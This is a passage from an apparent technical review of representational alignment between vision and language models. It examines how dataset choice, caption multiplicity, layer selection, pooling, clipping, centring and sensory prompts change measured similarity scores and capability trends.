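Balestriero and LeCun have run a small part of such a grid. They varied the share of good views, the number of training samples and the number of different images for one 33-million-parameter encoder. From the first 45 runs, they derived a formula for how often the encoder retrieves the right caption, then used it to predict 85 new runs. The typical error was 0.0093, about the same as the difference between two runs with different seeds, but the formula overestimated good-view runs that were four times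 longer than any it was fitted to. In the same grid, the bad-view Wikipedia score stayed between 0.054 and 0.057 as the number of images increased from 0.4 million to 51 million at equal training length, while the good-view score rose from 0.090 to 0.115.

A first step that would take less compute is to use language models with published training checkpoints, such as OLMo. One could compare a small model late in training with a large one early in training, chosen so that they predict held-out text equally well. If they align equally well with vision models, the original trend reflects how well a model predicts text, and size matters only because larger models predict text better. If the larger model aligns better, size or width has an effect of its own, and the comparison of deep and wide models would show which.

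## How results depend on the evaluation data

A similarity score compares two models on one set of items. If other items would change how the same models rank by similarity, the claim that model A resembles model B is partly about the items. This is already a concern for the capability trend, which *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* found to be much clearer on some sets of captions than on others.

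### How a ranking can flip

Take three invented models that look at an object's shape and colour, each expressed as one number. Model A represents both, B only the shape and C only the colour. In a collection of tools, the shapes vary three times as widely as the colours. In a collection of tulips, the colours vary three times as widely as the shapes. If shape and colour are unrelated in both collections, linear CKA gives these scores:

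| Pair | Tools | Tulips |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| A and C | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| B and C | 0 | 0 |

Model A resembles model B on a dataset of tools and model C on a dataset of tulips, even though the models themselves haven't changed. Both results are correct because CKA gives most weight to whatever varies most, and that depends on the dataset.

The correlation between the two columns is −0.32, so the ranking on tools is a poor predictor of the ranking on tulips. A correlation of 1 would mean that the relative similarities carry over perfectly, even if every score were lower on one dataset.

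### Sixty-four vision models on 23 datasets

Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, applied this test to 64 vision models. Thirty had learned to classify labelled images, 20 were self-supervised, meaning that they had learned from images without labels, and 14 had learned to match images with text. The 23 datasets were of four types:

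- ten natural collections with many kinds of object, such as ImageNet
- six natural collections from a single domain, such as flowers, pets or aircraft
- four specialised collections of satellite or medical images
- three "structured" collections, including one of textures.

For each dataset, they computed linear CKA between every pair of models using at most 10,000 images, which gave 2,016 scores. They then correlated the scores between every pair of datasets and repeated the calculation for subsets of models.

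The average correlation over all models was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. Squaring the average suggests that scores on one dataset typically account for a little over half of the variation in scores on another. Ciernik and colleagues conclude that similarities rarely transfer between datasets, which seems too strong for the ranking but fair for the scores. Scores on the natural-image datasets with many objects agreed well with one another, while those on the aircraft photographs and two medical datasets agreed with scores on almost no other dataset.

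The training objective had the largest effect on how stable the similarities between models were across datasets. Similarities among self-supervised models were the most stable, and those between image-text models and supervised classifiers were the least. Architecture and size mattered less. Objective and training data were closely linked in this sample, since only image-text models had trained on the largest collections. As a check, Ciernik and colleagues picked six models, a convolutional network and a large transformer for each objective. For each of the six, similarities to self-supervised models were the most stable.

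Ciernik and colleagues suggest that labels and captions teach a model particular categories, which suit some datasets better than others. But the result could also be partly statistical. Suppose a dataset shifts each score at random with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the underlying similarities in a group of models have a standard deviation of 0.15, the expected correlation between datasets is 0.9. If they have a standard deviation of only 0.05, the expected correlation is 0.5, even though the random shifts are no larger. Self-supervised training tasks are very diverse, as Ciernik and colleagues note, so the similarities among these models may simply vary more.

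High consistency does not necessarily mean that a representation is more general. In a smaller experiment, four networks trained on photographs of scenes gave more consistent similarities than the same four architectures trained on ImageNet. The narrower training data may have left fewer good solutions.

The main pattern held with RSA and with a version of CKA that emphasises close neighbours, although under this version of CKA supervised models became more consistent than image-text models. The study did not include language models or mutual kNN, so it is unknown how stable the vision-language rankings are.

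### Whether similar models perform similarly

Ciernik and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on each model's representations and compared the models' accuracy. On most single-domain datasets, such as flowers and pets, pairs of models with similar representations had similar accuracy. On ImageNet the relation was weak, and many pairs with dissimilar representations did well. This may be because ImageNet photographs contain more cues, including backgrounds, so a model can classify them in several ways.

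They infer that whether the Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds depends on the dataset. But the hypothesis predicts that good models will be more alike than poor ones, not that two poor models with the same accuracy will be alike, so their test does not quite test it. The pairs of models that are accurate but dissimilar on ImageNet do count against the idea that all strong models are alike, at least at current levels of performance.

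### The choice of categories and items

Even within one kind of data, the choice of items can matter more than the effect under study. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) showed this for vowels in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*. The two lowest resonances of the vocal tract place each vowel on a plane, and the distances on that plane provide an independent standard for how the vowels relate acoustically. Khaous and Wisniewski used RSA to compare 27 representations, ranging from trained speech models to untrained networks, with this standard in 15 languages.

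Trained models led simple features of the sound spectrum by 0.0545. Two analysts who each picked five English vowel categories at random would report leads that differ by 0.146 on average, more than twice the lead itself. The number of categories had no measurable effect on the lead, so the differences would come from which categories the analysts picked.

The rankings were more robust than the scores. The rankings of all 27 representations on two random sets of 14 categories had a correlation of 0.93. With sets of five categories, the correlation dropped to 0.54, and it dropped further to 0.31 without the untrained networks and other controls, which are easy to tell apart from good models.

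Merging the 28 English categories into 12 raised the scores of the six weakest representations by 0.12 and those of the six strongest by 0.03, which narrowed the gap between them. The experiment compared models with an acoustic standard rather than with each other, but a similar effect in vision-language data could hide part of a capability trend.

Other studies look at individual items. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) maps several models into a common space and scores each item by how similar the models' vectors for it are. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) uses a related score for agreement among vision models. Selecting images by this score was enough to raise or lower the vision models' measured alignment with language models. The disagreement is also partly systematic, because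 *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (2026) found that one model's representation of an item can predict how much several models will disagree about it. A benchmark with many items that models represent similarly will thus show more convergence than one with few.

### One image with many captions

The original benchmark pairs each image with one caption, but an image can fit many captions and vice versa. In the Wikipedia collection, 7.1% of captions belong to more than one image and 24.6% of images have more than one caption.

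Koepke and colleagues tested images and captions that are no longer paired one-to-one, using CycleReward, a dataset with 12 generated images for each text prompt and 11 generated captions for each real image. They kept one query per prompt or real image and added the other images or captions to the gallery step by step. According to the main text, any image or caption from the right source counted as a match.

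| Measure | More images per caption | More captions per image |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual kNN, *k* = 10 | fell from 0.119 to 0.012 | fell from 0.110 to 0.008 |
| Linear CKA | stayed between 0.63 and 0.66 | stayed between 0.47 and 0.50 |
| RSA | stayed between 0.56 and 0.59 | stayed between 0.37 and 0.40 |

Mutual kNN also fell at *k* = 1 and *k* = *n*/100. The pattern was the same at *k* = 1 and *k* = 10 for real Wikipedia images and captions with up to five partners each.

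Much of this drop comes from how the measure works. Suppose the caption "a ferry at dusk" has 12 pictures. For one of them, the vision model's ten nearest neighbours may all be other pictures with that caption. The language model has only one vector for the caption, and the procedure excludes it because it belongs to the query, so the language model's list contains only other captions. The two lists then share nothing, even if the models arrange different scenes similarly.

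Letting *k* grow with the gallery does not solve the problem. With 1,000 captions and 12,000 images, setting *k* = *n*/100 gives *k* = 120. That is 1% of the images but 12% of the distinct captions, so the two lists cover neighbourhoods of very different sizes.

The matching rule may add to the drop. The formula in the appendix keeps only the first copy of each caption and then seems to compare individual entries rather than sources, so a neighbouring image would count only if it were the first one listed for its caption. This alone could cut the score to about a twelfth, or 0.010, close to the measured 0.012.

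Koepke and colleagues' variable-*k* measure, which keeps the radius of the neighbourhood fixed, remained stable. For this test they adapted it to count sources instead of individual items, so that 11 pictures of the same ferry within the radius count once. The adapted measure may slightly overstate agreement, because other copies of the query's caption stay in the gallery and its own source can count as a shared neighbour. But CKA and RSA also stayed level without any such adjustment, so the models' agreement is unlikely to have actually fallen by a factor of ten.

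Koepke and colleagues therefore describe the drop as a limitation of the protocol. Unlike the drop in large one-to-one galleries, it is not evidence of divergence. The experiment also does not show whether models would converge if their training data lacked one-to-one pairs, a case Huh and colleagues' theory does not cover.

### Common words and rare words

Models may also agree more about things they have seen often. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, tested this with English words, whose frequency is easy to estimate. They sorted common words by frequency and measured mutual kNN at *k* = 10 between language models and text embedding models, using 500 words at a time. Alignment was higher for more frequent words and approximately followed

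alignment = a − b/√f,

where f is the frequency, a is the limit for very common words and b sets how fast alignment drops. If one group of words is four times rarer than another, its shortfall from a is twice as large. An average over random samples has an error that shrinks in the same way, so the researchers attribute the pattern to noise from scarce training data. It persisted when they used only words that every model reads as a single token, and when they used only nouns, only verbs or only adjectives.

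The explanation is plausible, but each group serves as its own gallery, so the gallery changes along with word frequency. A group of 500 rare words may contain fewer clear neighbours than a group of 500 common ones. Comparing rare and common words within one fixed gallery would help to separate the two explanations.

Bangachev and colleagues studied only text in this experiment. If the explanation is right and extends to images, vision and language models should agree more about dogs than about okapis, and more training data should narrow the difference. Such a result would favour the hypothesis, but it would not explain the whole vision-language gap, because the same-modality comparisons on ImageNet indicate that the gap is not just random noise.

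### How much information the two inputs share

Tjandrasuwita, Ekbote and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment*, directly varied how much information two inputs shared. They built synthetic data in which each item had two inputs, with some features appearing in both and others in only one. The label depended on a fixed number of features, and the researchers varied how many of those appeared in only one input. They also passed the second input through a reversible nonlinear transformation, which changed its form without losing information. Then they trained a separate encoder on each input and compared the encoders' representations with CKA.

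The encoders' maximum alignment fell as more of the relevant features became private, meaning present in only one of the two inputs. Deeper encoders could largely undo the transformation when the inputs shared most of the relevant information, but depth helped much less when they shared less of it. Encoders that performed better were also more aligned when all the relevant information was shared. When most of it was private, this correlation disappeared on average and was sometimes negative, although deeper encoders still performed better. So models can become more capable without becoming more alike if they improve by using information that the other input lacks.

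The researchers then damaged the Wikipedia pairs by deleting characters from the captions or replacing pixels with noise, which reduced alignment with DINOv2. At 5% damage, alignment still rose strongly with language-model performance, but at 25% and 45% the relation disappeared. This is weaker evidence than the synthetic experiment because deleting characters also produces garbled text that is rare in language models' training data.

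The correlation between alignment and accuracy varies just as much across existing datasets. It was 0.94 and 0.97 for images of digits paired with recordings of spoken digits, which carry nearly the same information. It ranged from −0.38 to 0.53 on four video datasets about emotion, sentiment, humour and sarcasm, where the words, face and voice can each carry information that the others lack.

*To Align or Not to Align* (2025) found that training representations to be more alike improved performance when the inputs shared most of the relevant information, but reduced the separate encoders' accuracy when that information was unique to one input. Tjandrasuwita and colleagues see the link between alignment and performance as a property of the dataset. The trend for more capable models to align more closely on image-caption pairs may be a special case, since captions largely repeat what the image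 shows.

### Similarity that is already in the inputs

Even untrained networks can agree with each other, because similar inputs tend to produce similar vectors, especially in the early layers. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, proposed a correction:

1. Make a table K₀ of the similarities between the raw inputs, and a table K of the similarities between their representations in one model.
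2. Find the number α for which αK₀ fits K best.
3. Subtract, leaving K − αK₀. Do the same for the other model and compare what remains.

In the first layer of an image network, two versions with heavily randomised weights had a CKA of 0.99, while a pretrained network and a version of it with further training had only 0.95. After the correction for pixel similarity, the scores were 0.43 and 0.72, so the trained pair scored higher, as expected. In a larger test, corrected CKA distinguished related trained networks from random ones in the first four of eight blocks, but almost never in the deeper blocks, where pixel similarity explains less of the representations' structure.

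Network design can have a similar effect. *Convergence Without Understanding*, a 2026 study of language models, reports an average CKA of 0.864 between untrained models and 0.612 between trained ones. It concludes that the agreement left after training comes from shared architecture and data statistics. The untrained models' score shows that a high CKA need not come from learning. But training could remove one kind of similarity and create another, so the scores don't establish where the trained models' agreement comes from.

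Vision-language comparisons are partly protected from this problem because pixels and letters have no common format, but simple features can still coincide. For example, images of coats of arms are similar even by a crude pixel measure, and their captions often share the words "coat of arms". Randomly re-pairing images and captions does not show how much such coincidences add to the score, because it removes every other correspondence too. One could instead remove pixel similarity from the vision model's table and word overlap from the language model's table, then compare what remains. This would probably remove some real knowledge as well, so the estimate would be cautious.

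### What a dataset-robust claim would have to show

Two models with the same distances between all items would agree perfectly on every dataset. The flips in the rankings across datasets therefore show that convergence is incomplete. Models could still be converging, because agreement could be rising on every dataset from different starting points and at different speeds.

Supporting that claim would require following the same models across many datasets and finding that stronger models agree more on nearly all of them. Ciernik and colleagues already have the scores for a first test among vision models. The test would compare, within each of their 23 datasets, the average similarity among the strongest third of models with that among the weakest third. The strongest third should also be more similar when only self-supervised models are compared, because differences in training objective could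 otherwise produce the result.

A vision-language version would need several further safeguards:

- Choose the datasets before seeing any alignment scores, and include rare objects and specialised images as well as common scenes. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) took a step in this direction by computing CKA among 23 language models on four datasets of general text, mathematics and questions about truthfulness.
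- Report each score next to the same-modality ceiling on the same items.
- Publish the list of items and categories, and repeat the analysis on random subsets of them. Khaous and Wisniewski found that summary statistics of a set of categories could not replace this.
- Count overlapping datasets as one. ImageNet and the three collections drawn from it, for example, are not four independent confirmations.
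- Where images have several captions, use a measure that treats them as one source.

The most demanding test would be to estimate how alignment rises with model capability on some datasets, then forecast the rise on others using only how much information their images and captions share. If the forecasts failed mainly where captions omit most of what the image shows, the data would be limiting alignment. If they also failed on well-described images of unfamiliar things, the trend would be specific to the kind of data on which it was found.

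## Layer, pooling and preprocessing choices

The scores so far come from comparing one vector per image with one vector per caption, but models produce many vectors for each input. An analyst has to pick a layer, combine its vectors and rescale the result. Most of these choices mainly raise or lower the scores, but the treatment of unusually large entries can also make scores fall with model capability instead of rising.

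### From many vectors to one

The original procedure averages a caption's token vectors, takes an image's class token, clips unusually large entries and scales every vector to length 1. You et al., who follow this procedure, specify that the average leaves out padding (the filler tokens that bring all captions in a batch to the same length) and that the clipping limits every entry to the range from −*t* to *t*.

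Each model has its own threshold *t*, which is the 95th percentile of the entries' absolute values across all layers, computed for each input and then averaged over the inputs. Because all layers share one threshold, the share of entries clipped varies by layer. A layer whose entries are all smaller than *t* in absolute value is unchanged. If every entry in a layer exceeded *t* in absolute value, the layer would keep only the signs of its entries.

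After the scaling, ordinary distance and cosine similarity give the same neighbours, because the squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is

2 − 2 · (cosine similarity).

Koepke and colleagues rely on this to search their large galleries by distance.

The main alternative to averaging is to use only the last token's vector. In a generative language model, each token's vector depends only on the text up to that point, so only the last one reflects the whole caption. But the model also uses that vector to predict the next word, which may have little to do with the picture.

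*The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) compares averaging over tokens with using a single token, taking the largest value of each entry, and attention-based pooling. The average aligned best with vision models on both CKA and mutual kNN, and its alignment kept improving as more tokens were included. Using DINOv2's class token for the images did not change this. However, the language model had generated these tokens itself rather than reading them from a given caption. A ten-word caption has far fewer tokens to average, so the gain there could be smaller.

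Sentence encoders have a prescribed pooling method. On 1,024 COCO pairs at *k* = 10, Shi and colleagues found a median score of 0.059 between vision models and three sentence encoders, compared with 0.043 for three generative language models. Every vision model scored higher with each encoder than with any language model. The comparison does not isolate pooling, because it used the encoders' final sentence vectors but the language models' middle layers, and the two kinds of model are also trained differently.

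### Where in the two models agreement appears

Most studies report only the highest score across layers. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* reports the mutual kNN score for every pair of layers. On the Wikipedia pairs, DINOv3 and Qwen3-8B agree mainly in their later layers, with a peak at layer 21 of 24 in DINOv3 and layer 30 of 36 in Qwen3-8B. This would make sense if the early layers of DINOv3 represent edges and textures and those of Qwen3-8B represent individual words, since a photograph and its caption have neither in common.

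Maps differ between pairs of models, even within the same modality. Two vision models show three broad blocks above 0.3 along the diagonal, so layers at similar depths resemble each other. Qwen3-8B and NV-Embed-v2, a text embedding model, score around 0.5 across many early and middle layers. By contrast, two generative language models often agree most in later layers. A plausible reason is that generative and embedding models process text similarly at first and then specialise for different tasks.

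The final layers never gave the maximum in these maps, and some were far below it. This is consistent with *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025), which reviews evidence that the middle layers of language models are often more informative than the last, especially in models that generate text, and that they resemble brain activity more closely.

But the last layer of a vision model can still score much higher than the middle one. In the COCO follow-up described earlier, moving from the middle to the last layer nearly tripled Shi and colleagues' scores with language models. For DINOv2 and the sentence encoder MPNet, it raised the score at *k* = 100 in a gallery of 10,000 from 0.077 to 0.429. The choice of language-model layer changed scores by at most a factor of 1.4. The class token may be partly responsible, since it may not have gathered much information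 from the patches halfway through the network. Averaging the patches at the middle layer would test this.

For two models with 24 and 36 layers, the maximum over layer pairs is the best of 864 scores, and this selection alone raises the result somewhat, even for unrelated models. Bangachev and colleagues avoid this by always using the middle layer of a language model, but this fixed choice can miss the layers where two models agree most.

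### How many directions carry the agreement

*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* also tests whether the agreement depends on the whole vector. The researchers kept only the leading principal components of each layer before measuring mutual kNN with DINOv2. On the Wikipedia pairs, components holding 40% of the variance were enough to preserve the score for most language models, and sometimes raised it slightly. About 100 dimensions accounted for most of the agreement, out of the 1,536 to 5,120 in the language models' vectors. On DOCCI, which has detailed captions, they had to keep more of the variance, but 100 dimensions of the language models were still mostly enough.

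Comparing 100 with 5,120 exaggerates the compression, because a gallery of 1,024 items can vary along at most 1,023 directions, however wide the model. 100 is about a tenth of the available directions. A larger gallery requires finer distinctions, so it might need more than 100.

Stronger compression made the alignment collapse, but in Koepke and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, RSA was highest with three components. The datasets differ, but the results are compatible. Three directions can capture the broad layout of a gallery, which is most of what RSA over all items measures, but they can't determine which ten of 1,023 captions are nearest. The overlap in mutual kNN therefore involves more than a few coarse contrasts, though 100 directions could still mostly distinguish categories.

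One can also select what to compare by feature instead of by variance. Bangachev and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, which represent each vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Of 16,384 features, 32 could be active for text models and 128 for image models. On COCO, mutual kNN was usually higher between these sparse versions than between the original vectors, especially for models of different modalities. MAE had aligned unusually poorly with other models, but most of that gap disappeared. The score therefore depends on how the representations are described, and models that score low on their original vectors can still share features.

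### Centring

Centring means subtracting the average vector of the gallery from every item. In a gallery of two items, (10, 1) and (10, −1), the cosine similarity between them is 0.98 because both have the same large first entry. After subtracting the average, (10, 0), they point in opposite directions and their similarity is −1. Without centring, a component common to all items can hide the differences between them.

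Bangachev and colleagues centred 30 representations of COCO items by subtracting each representation's average, rescaled the vectors to length 1 and compared every pair. Alignment rose for every pair, and the pattern was consistent across datasets and measures. They see the average as part of each model's bias, which comes from its design and training and carries no information about the items. The gain can be modest. In Shi and colleagues' tests with sentence encoders, centring instead of clipping raised the score by a median of 9%, compared with 17% for averaging five captions per image.

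Linear CKA already centres the vectors, so only the rescaling afterwards can change its score. A gain for every pair doesn't show what happens to the capability trend, because centring could raise scores more for small models than for large ones.

### A trend that depends on clipping

Shi and colleagues compared five sizes of BLOOMZ, from 0.56 to 7.1 billion parameters, with 17 vision models on the Wikipedia pairs. For each vision model, they computed the rank correlation between the score and the language model's size, then averaged the 17 correlations. They did this both with the original clipping and scaling and with scaling alone. The scores below are for the middle layers, after subtracting the average score under random re-pairing.

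| | Clipped and scaled | Scaled only |
|---|---|---|
| CKA: size trend | 0.70 | −1.00 |
| CKA: average scores across the five sizes | 0.113 to 0.130 | 0.007 to 0.014 |
| Mutual kNN: size trend | 0.84 | −0.92 |
| Mutual kNN: average scores across the five sizes | 0.034 to 0.041 | 0.018 to 0.024 |

A trend of −1.00 means that CKA fell at every step up in size for all 17 vision models. Rank correlations ignore the magnitude of the changes, which are small here, and there are only five sizes. The positive CKA trend has a p-value of 0.117, and the other three trends have p-values between 0.017 and 0.033 before any correction for multiple tests. Model width does not explain the reversal, since reducing every model to 128 principal components left the mid-depth trends unchanged under both treatments.

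A few very large activations could produce such a reversal. This is conjecture, but an invented example shows how it would work. The vectors for three captions each have 1,000 ordinary entries of 1 or −1, plus one huge entry. A and B agree on 650 of the ordinary entries, while A and C agree on 500, as unrelated captions would. The huge entry is 300 for A and B and 600 for C.

- Without clipping, the cosine similarity is 0.9923 between A and B and 0.9931 between A and C. The unrelated caption is the nearer neighbour.
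- With clipping at 2, the similarities are 0.303 and 0.004, and the related caption is clearly nearer.

If the huge entry were 300 for all three captions, B would stay nearer even without clipping. The entry causes trouble because it varies between captions, and averaging over tokens could produce that variation. Language models often produce huge values at the first token of a text. Averaging turns a value of 6,000 there into 300 for a 20-token caption and 600 for a 10-token one, so neighbours would partly reflect caption length. If the huge values grew with model size, unclipped alignment could fall even while the ordinary entries became better aligned with vision.

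Two of Shi and colleagues' observations fit this account. CKA drops by roughly a factor of ten without clipping. In LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, the layer that varies along the largest effective number of directions is late in the network with clipping but at the input without it, as one would expect if a few entries dominated the later layers. Neither observation shows that huge entries grow with model size in BLOOMZ. One could test this by zeroing only the few largest coordinates and checking whether the trend turns positive.

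The clipped result may also be misleading, because clipping flattens ordinary entries too, and its single threshold may affect models of different depths differently.

### Which choices can change the sign of a trend

The next table gives Shi and colleagues' size trends for four families before any correction for chance. The first four columns of numbers use the original clipping.

| Family | Mutual kNN, layer maximum | Mutual kNN, middle layers | Mutual kNN, last layers | CKA, layer maximum | CKA, layer maximum, no clipping |
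|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.43 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.68 | −0.50 |
| OpenLLaMA | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.88 | −0.26 |
| Pythia | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.68 |

With clipping, the mutual kNN trend stays positive for every choice of layers, though its strength varies. The choice can matter more for other measures. Debiased CKA, a version in which unrelated representations score zero on average, has a trend of 1.00 across LLaMA-1 sizes at both the middle and the last layers, but −0.38 for the layer maximum. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each here, so their trends are weak evidence about the effect of size, but they do show that an analyst's choice can easily reverse the trend in such a short series.

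Dropping the clipping reverses the CKA trend in two of the four families and weakens it in the others. This doesn't overturn the main evidence of Huh and colleagues, who used mutual kNN with the layer maximum. The mutual kNN reversal in BLOOMZ concerns the middle layers. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* mentions normalisation but not clipping in its method description, and it still found a positive trend on DOCCI. It also found that final-layer alignment generally predicted language models' ARC scores less well than the layer maximum did.

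For pooling and centring, the evidence so far concerns the level of the scores. Nobody should assume that they leave trends alone, since the same would have seemed reasonable for clipping. A study that claims a capability trend should therefore report:

- the trend at two or more fixed relative depths as well as for the layer maximum, and the layers that gave the maximum
- which tokens went into each vector, and whether the image vector is a class token or an average of patches
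- the clipping threshold and the share of entries it changed at each layer
- the trend with clipping, without it and with centring
- the scores themselves next to any rank correlation.

Once the researchers have stored the vectors from every layer, none of this requires running the models again.

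## How prompts and context change measured alignment

Pooling, clipping and centring all start from vectors that a model has already computed. The text around a caption changes the vectors themselves.

A vision encoder such as DINOv2 computes the same vectors for a photograph every time. A generative language model computes each token's vector from that token and all the text before it, so the caption "awaiting a pitch" gets different vectors after a paragraph about baseball than after one about selling software. Text after the caption can't change the caption's vectors. But if the model continues writing, each new token's vector depends on the caption, and an analyst can use those vectors too. The new tokens' vectors also vary from run to run if the model picks its words partly at random.

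A language model's representation of a caption therefore depends on what text comes before the caption and which tokens the researcher includes. Huh and colleagues used the caption alone, with no generated text, and most of the reanalyses did the same.

### Asking a text-only model to see or hear

Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025), in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, tested whether a short instruction brings a language model's representations closer to those of a vision or audio encoder. Isola and Cheung also co-wrote the original 2024 study. The language models were six sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, which the researchers describe as trained only on text. They were compared with the base-size DINOv2 for images and with BEATs, which was trained on sound recordings, for audio. The image data were 1,024 image-text pairs from Wikipedia and 1,024 from DCI, a collection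 of photographs with detailed descriptions. The audio data were 975 captioned clips each from AudioCaps and Clotho.

Each caption went into one of three prompts. The SEE prompt included an instruction to imagine seeing what the caption described, the HEAR prompt included an instruction to imagine hearing it, and the no-cue prompt had no reference to either sense. The model then wrote 128 tokens. For a caption about a batter, catcher and umpire awaiting a pitch, the 32-billion-parameter model wrote about the catcher's helmet, chest protector and knee pads under SEE, and about the crowd and the tapping of the bat under HEAR.

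The representation is the average over the generated tokens and over all layers,

z = (1/(L·T)) · Σ_ℓ Σ_t h(ℓ, t),

where L is the number of layers, T the number of generated tokens and h(ℓ, t) the vector of generated token t at layer ℓ. Wang and colleagues compared these averages with the encoders by mutual kNN.

Alignment was higher when the model generated text than when it processed the caption in a single pass, even without a cue. With the largest model, the SEE cue raised alignment with DINOv2 and lowered it with BEATs, while the HEAR cue did the opposite. When the model generated no text, adding either cue to the prompt lowered alignment.

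The paper plots these scores without listing them. A 2026 follow-up by the same three researchers, *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, gives figures for Qwen3-14B with the SEE prompt and DINOv2 on Wikipedia pairs. The last column shows how far down the language model's list of neighbours a search must go to find one of the image's ten nearest neighbours.

| Vector used for the caption | Neighbour overlap, *k* = 1 | Neighbour overlap, *k* = 10 | Median rank of first match |
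|---|---|---|---|
| Average over generated tokens | 0.052 | 0.121 | 7 |
| Average over caption tokens | 0.027 | 0.078 | 12 |
| Last caption token | 0.022 | 0.062 | 19 |
| Last generated token | 0.008 | 0.029 | 39 |

Debiased CKA rose from 0.184 with prompt tokens to 0.410 with generated ones. Neighbour overlap rose proportionally more at *k* = 1 than at *k* = 10, so generation does more than make the broadest categories more distinct.

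The table probably overstates the gain over the usual protocol because it uses the final layer. The follow-up found that prompt tokens align best at middle layers, while generated tokens align well at late ones. The usual protocol searches over layers, which would probably raise the scores for caption tokens more than those for generated tokens. The 2025 experiment avoids this problem because it averaged over all layers for both kinds of vector. The follow-up also lists 0.154 elsewhere for what looks like the same quantity as the 0.121, so its scores are safest to compare within one table.

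### Output length, model size and wording

At 32 or 64 tokens, the models often did little more than restate the request. Alignment rose as they wrote more, up to 256 tokens, but could fall again at 512, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the text drifting away from the caption. At 256 tokens, either sensory cue gave the 32-billion-parameter model higher alignment with both encoders than the neutral prompt did, so part of the gain at this length is unrelated to the sense named in the prompt. The researchers' explanation is that many sounds, such as barking, have visible sources.

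Larger models aligned better with each encoder under the matching cue and separated the two cues more clearly. Wang and colleagues projected each caption's vector onto the line from the average HEAR vector to the average SEE vector. The gap between the two groups grew from 1.95 standard deviations in the 4-billion-parameter model to 2.65 in the 32-billion one on the Wikipedia captions, and from 3.14 to 4.52 on AudioCaps. Some of this growth could be an artifact of width, because the line was computed from the same vectors it was used to separate, and wider models have more directions in which the groups can differ by chance. Repeating the measurement on captions not used to compute the line would show how much.

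The wording of the instruction also affects alignment. Ten verbs, including "explain", "wonder" and "write", gave the same overall pattern at somewhat different levels, and "describe" could give higher alignment than "imagine". The null prompt replaced the instruction with a random DCI caption, which adds text but no request. A closer control kept the sensory words and removed only the command. Phrases like "they imagined seeing" gave much lower alignment than "imagine what it would be like to see", so high alignment depends on the model following the instruction and not only on the sensory words.

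### Revealing structure or writing a better caption

Wang and colleagues think a text-only model already has some visual structure, which the cue brings out. But the model may simply be writing a richer caption, and the ImageNet and DOCCI experiments showed that richer captions raise alignment anyway.

The cues fail without generation, which seems to favour the caption explanation, because a cue that activated visual structure might be expected to change the caption's own vectors. But the single-pass average, as the paper defines it, includes the cue's tokens. Their vectors are the same for every caption, so they add a constant that can obscure the differences between captions. Averaging over only the caption tokens, or centring the vectors, would give a fairer test.

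Editing the generated text changes alignment in the expected direction. When Qwen3-32B rewrote SEE texts as descriptions of sound, their alignment with BEATs rose and their alignment with DINOv2 fell. Rewriting HEAR texts as visual descriptions had the opposite effect. Removing the sensory language from 256-token outputs lowered alignment with both encoders. This last edit was meant to preserve the content, but in the baseball example it replaced the helmet, chest protector and knee pads with "protective equipment". Losing ordinary information like this would explain the drop as well as losing the sensory language would.

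To check that visual vocabulary alone doesn't raise the score, Wang and colleagues added ten random visual attributes to each caption. Alignment fell, and it fell further when the random words replaced the caption. This rules out a benefit from generic visual words but not from plausible guesses. When asked to picture a species known as the stinking beetle, the model described a small, dark body and a hard exoskeleton. The beetle's nearest neighbours changed from a mixture that included a skink and an abbey to mostly insects and spiders. Those details fit so many beetles that they would help even if the one in the photograph were brown. Such a mistake would hardly lower the mutual kNN score, since the score kept most of its value when Weng and colleagues replaced captions with ones from similar scenes.

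The authors concede that sensory prompts may encourage a model to invent details that the caption doesn't support. They regard this as acceptable, even desirable, for generative uses but a problem where accuracy matters. Invented details can also lower alignment. For "MOLA map of Suess", the no-cue output correctly explained that MOLA was a laser instrument for mapping Mars. The SEE output digressed to Narnia and Dr. Seuss, and the caption lost neighbours it had shared with the image.

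The strongest evidence for the caption explanation comes from the follow-up, in which one model was given another's text. OLMo3-7B aligned better with DINOv2 when it was given descriptions by the stronger Qwen3-14B than when it was given its own, so the benefit carries over to a model that didn't write the text. Qwen3's alignment rose at first as it received more of OLMo3's text, then declined. OLMo3's text contained errors, such as placing Dublin's Poolbeg power station near Toronto.

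When the researchers switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode and inserted "Let me recall what I know" at the start of its answer, alignment rose sharply at those tokens, before the answer had described anything. Richer captions do not easily explain this rise, because the phrase contains no information about the scene. The model must have been drawing on the caption and its own knowledge. However, this explains only a spike at a few positions, not the whole gain. In the ordinary generations, the best single token reached a CKA of only 0.291, while averaging over all tokens gave 0.411.

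Rereading may also contribute to the gain. The outputs often repeat the caption early on, and the vectors of the repeated words can draw on the complete caption, unlike those of the original words. The follow-up cites a finding by Springer and colleagues that repeating a text improves its embedding. None of the controls described here isolates this effect. One could test it by repeating each caption until it fills 128 tokens and measuring how much of the gain appears without new words.

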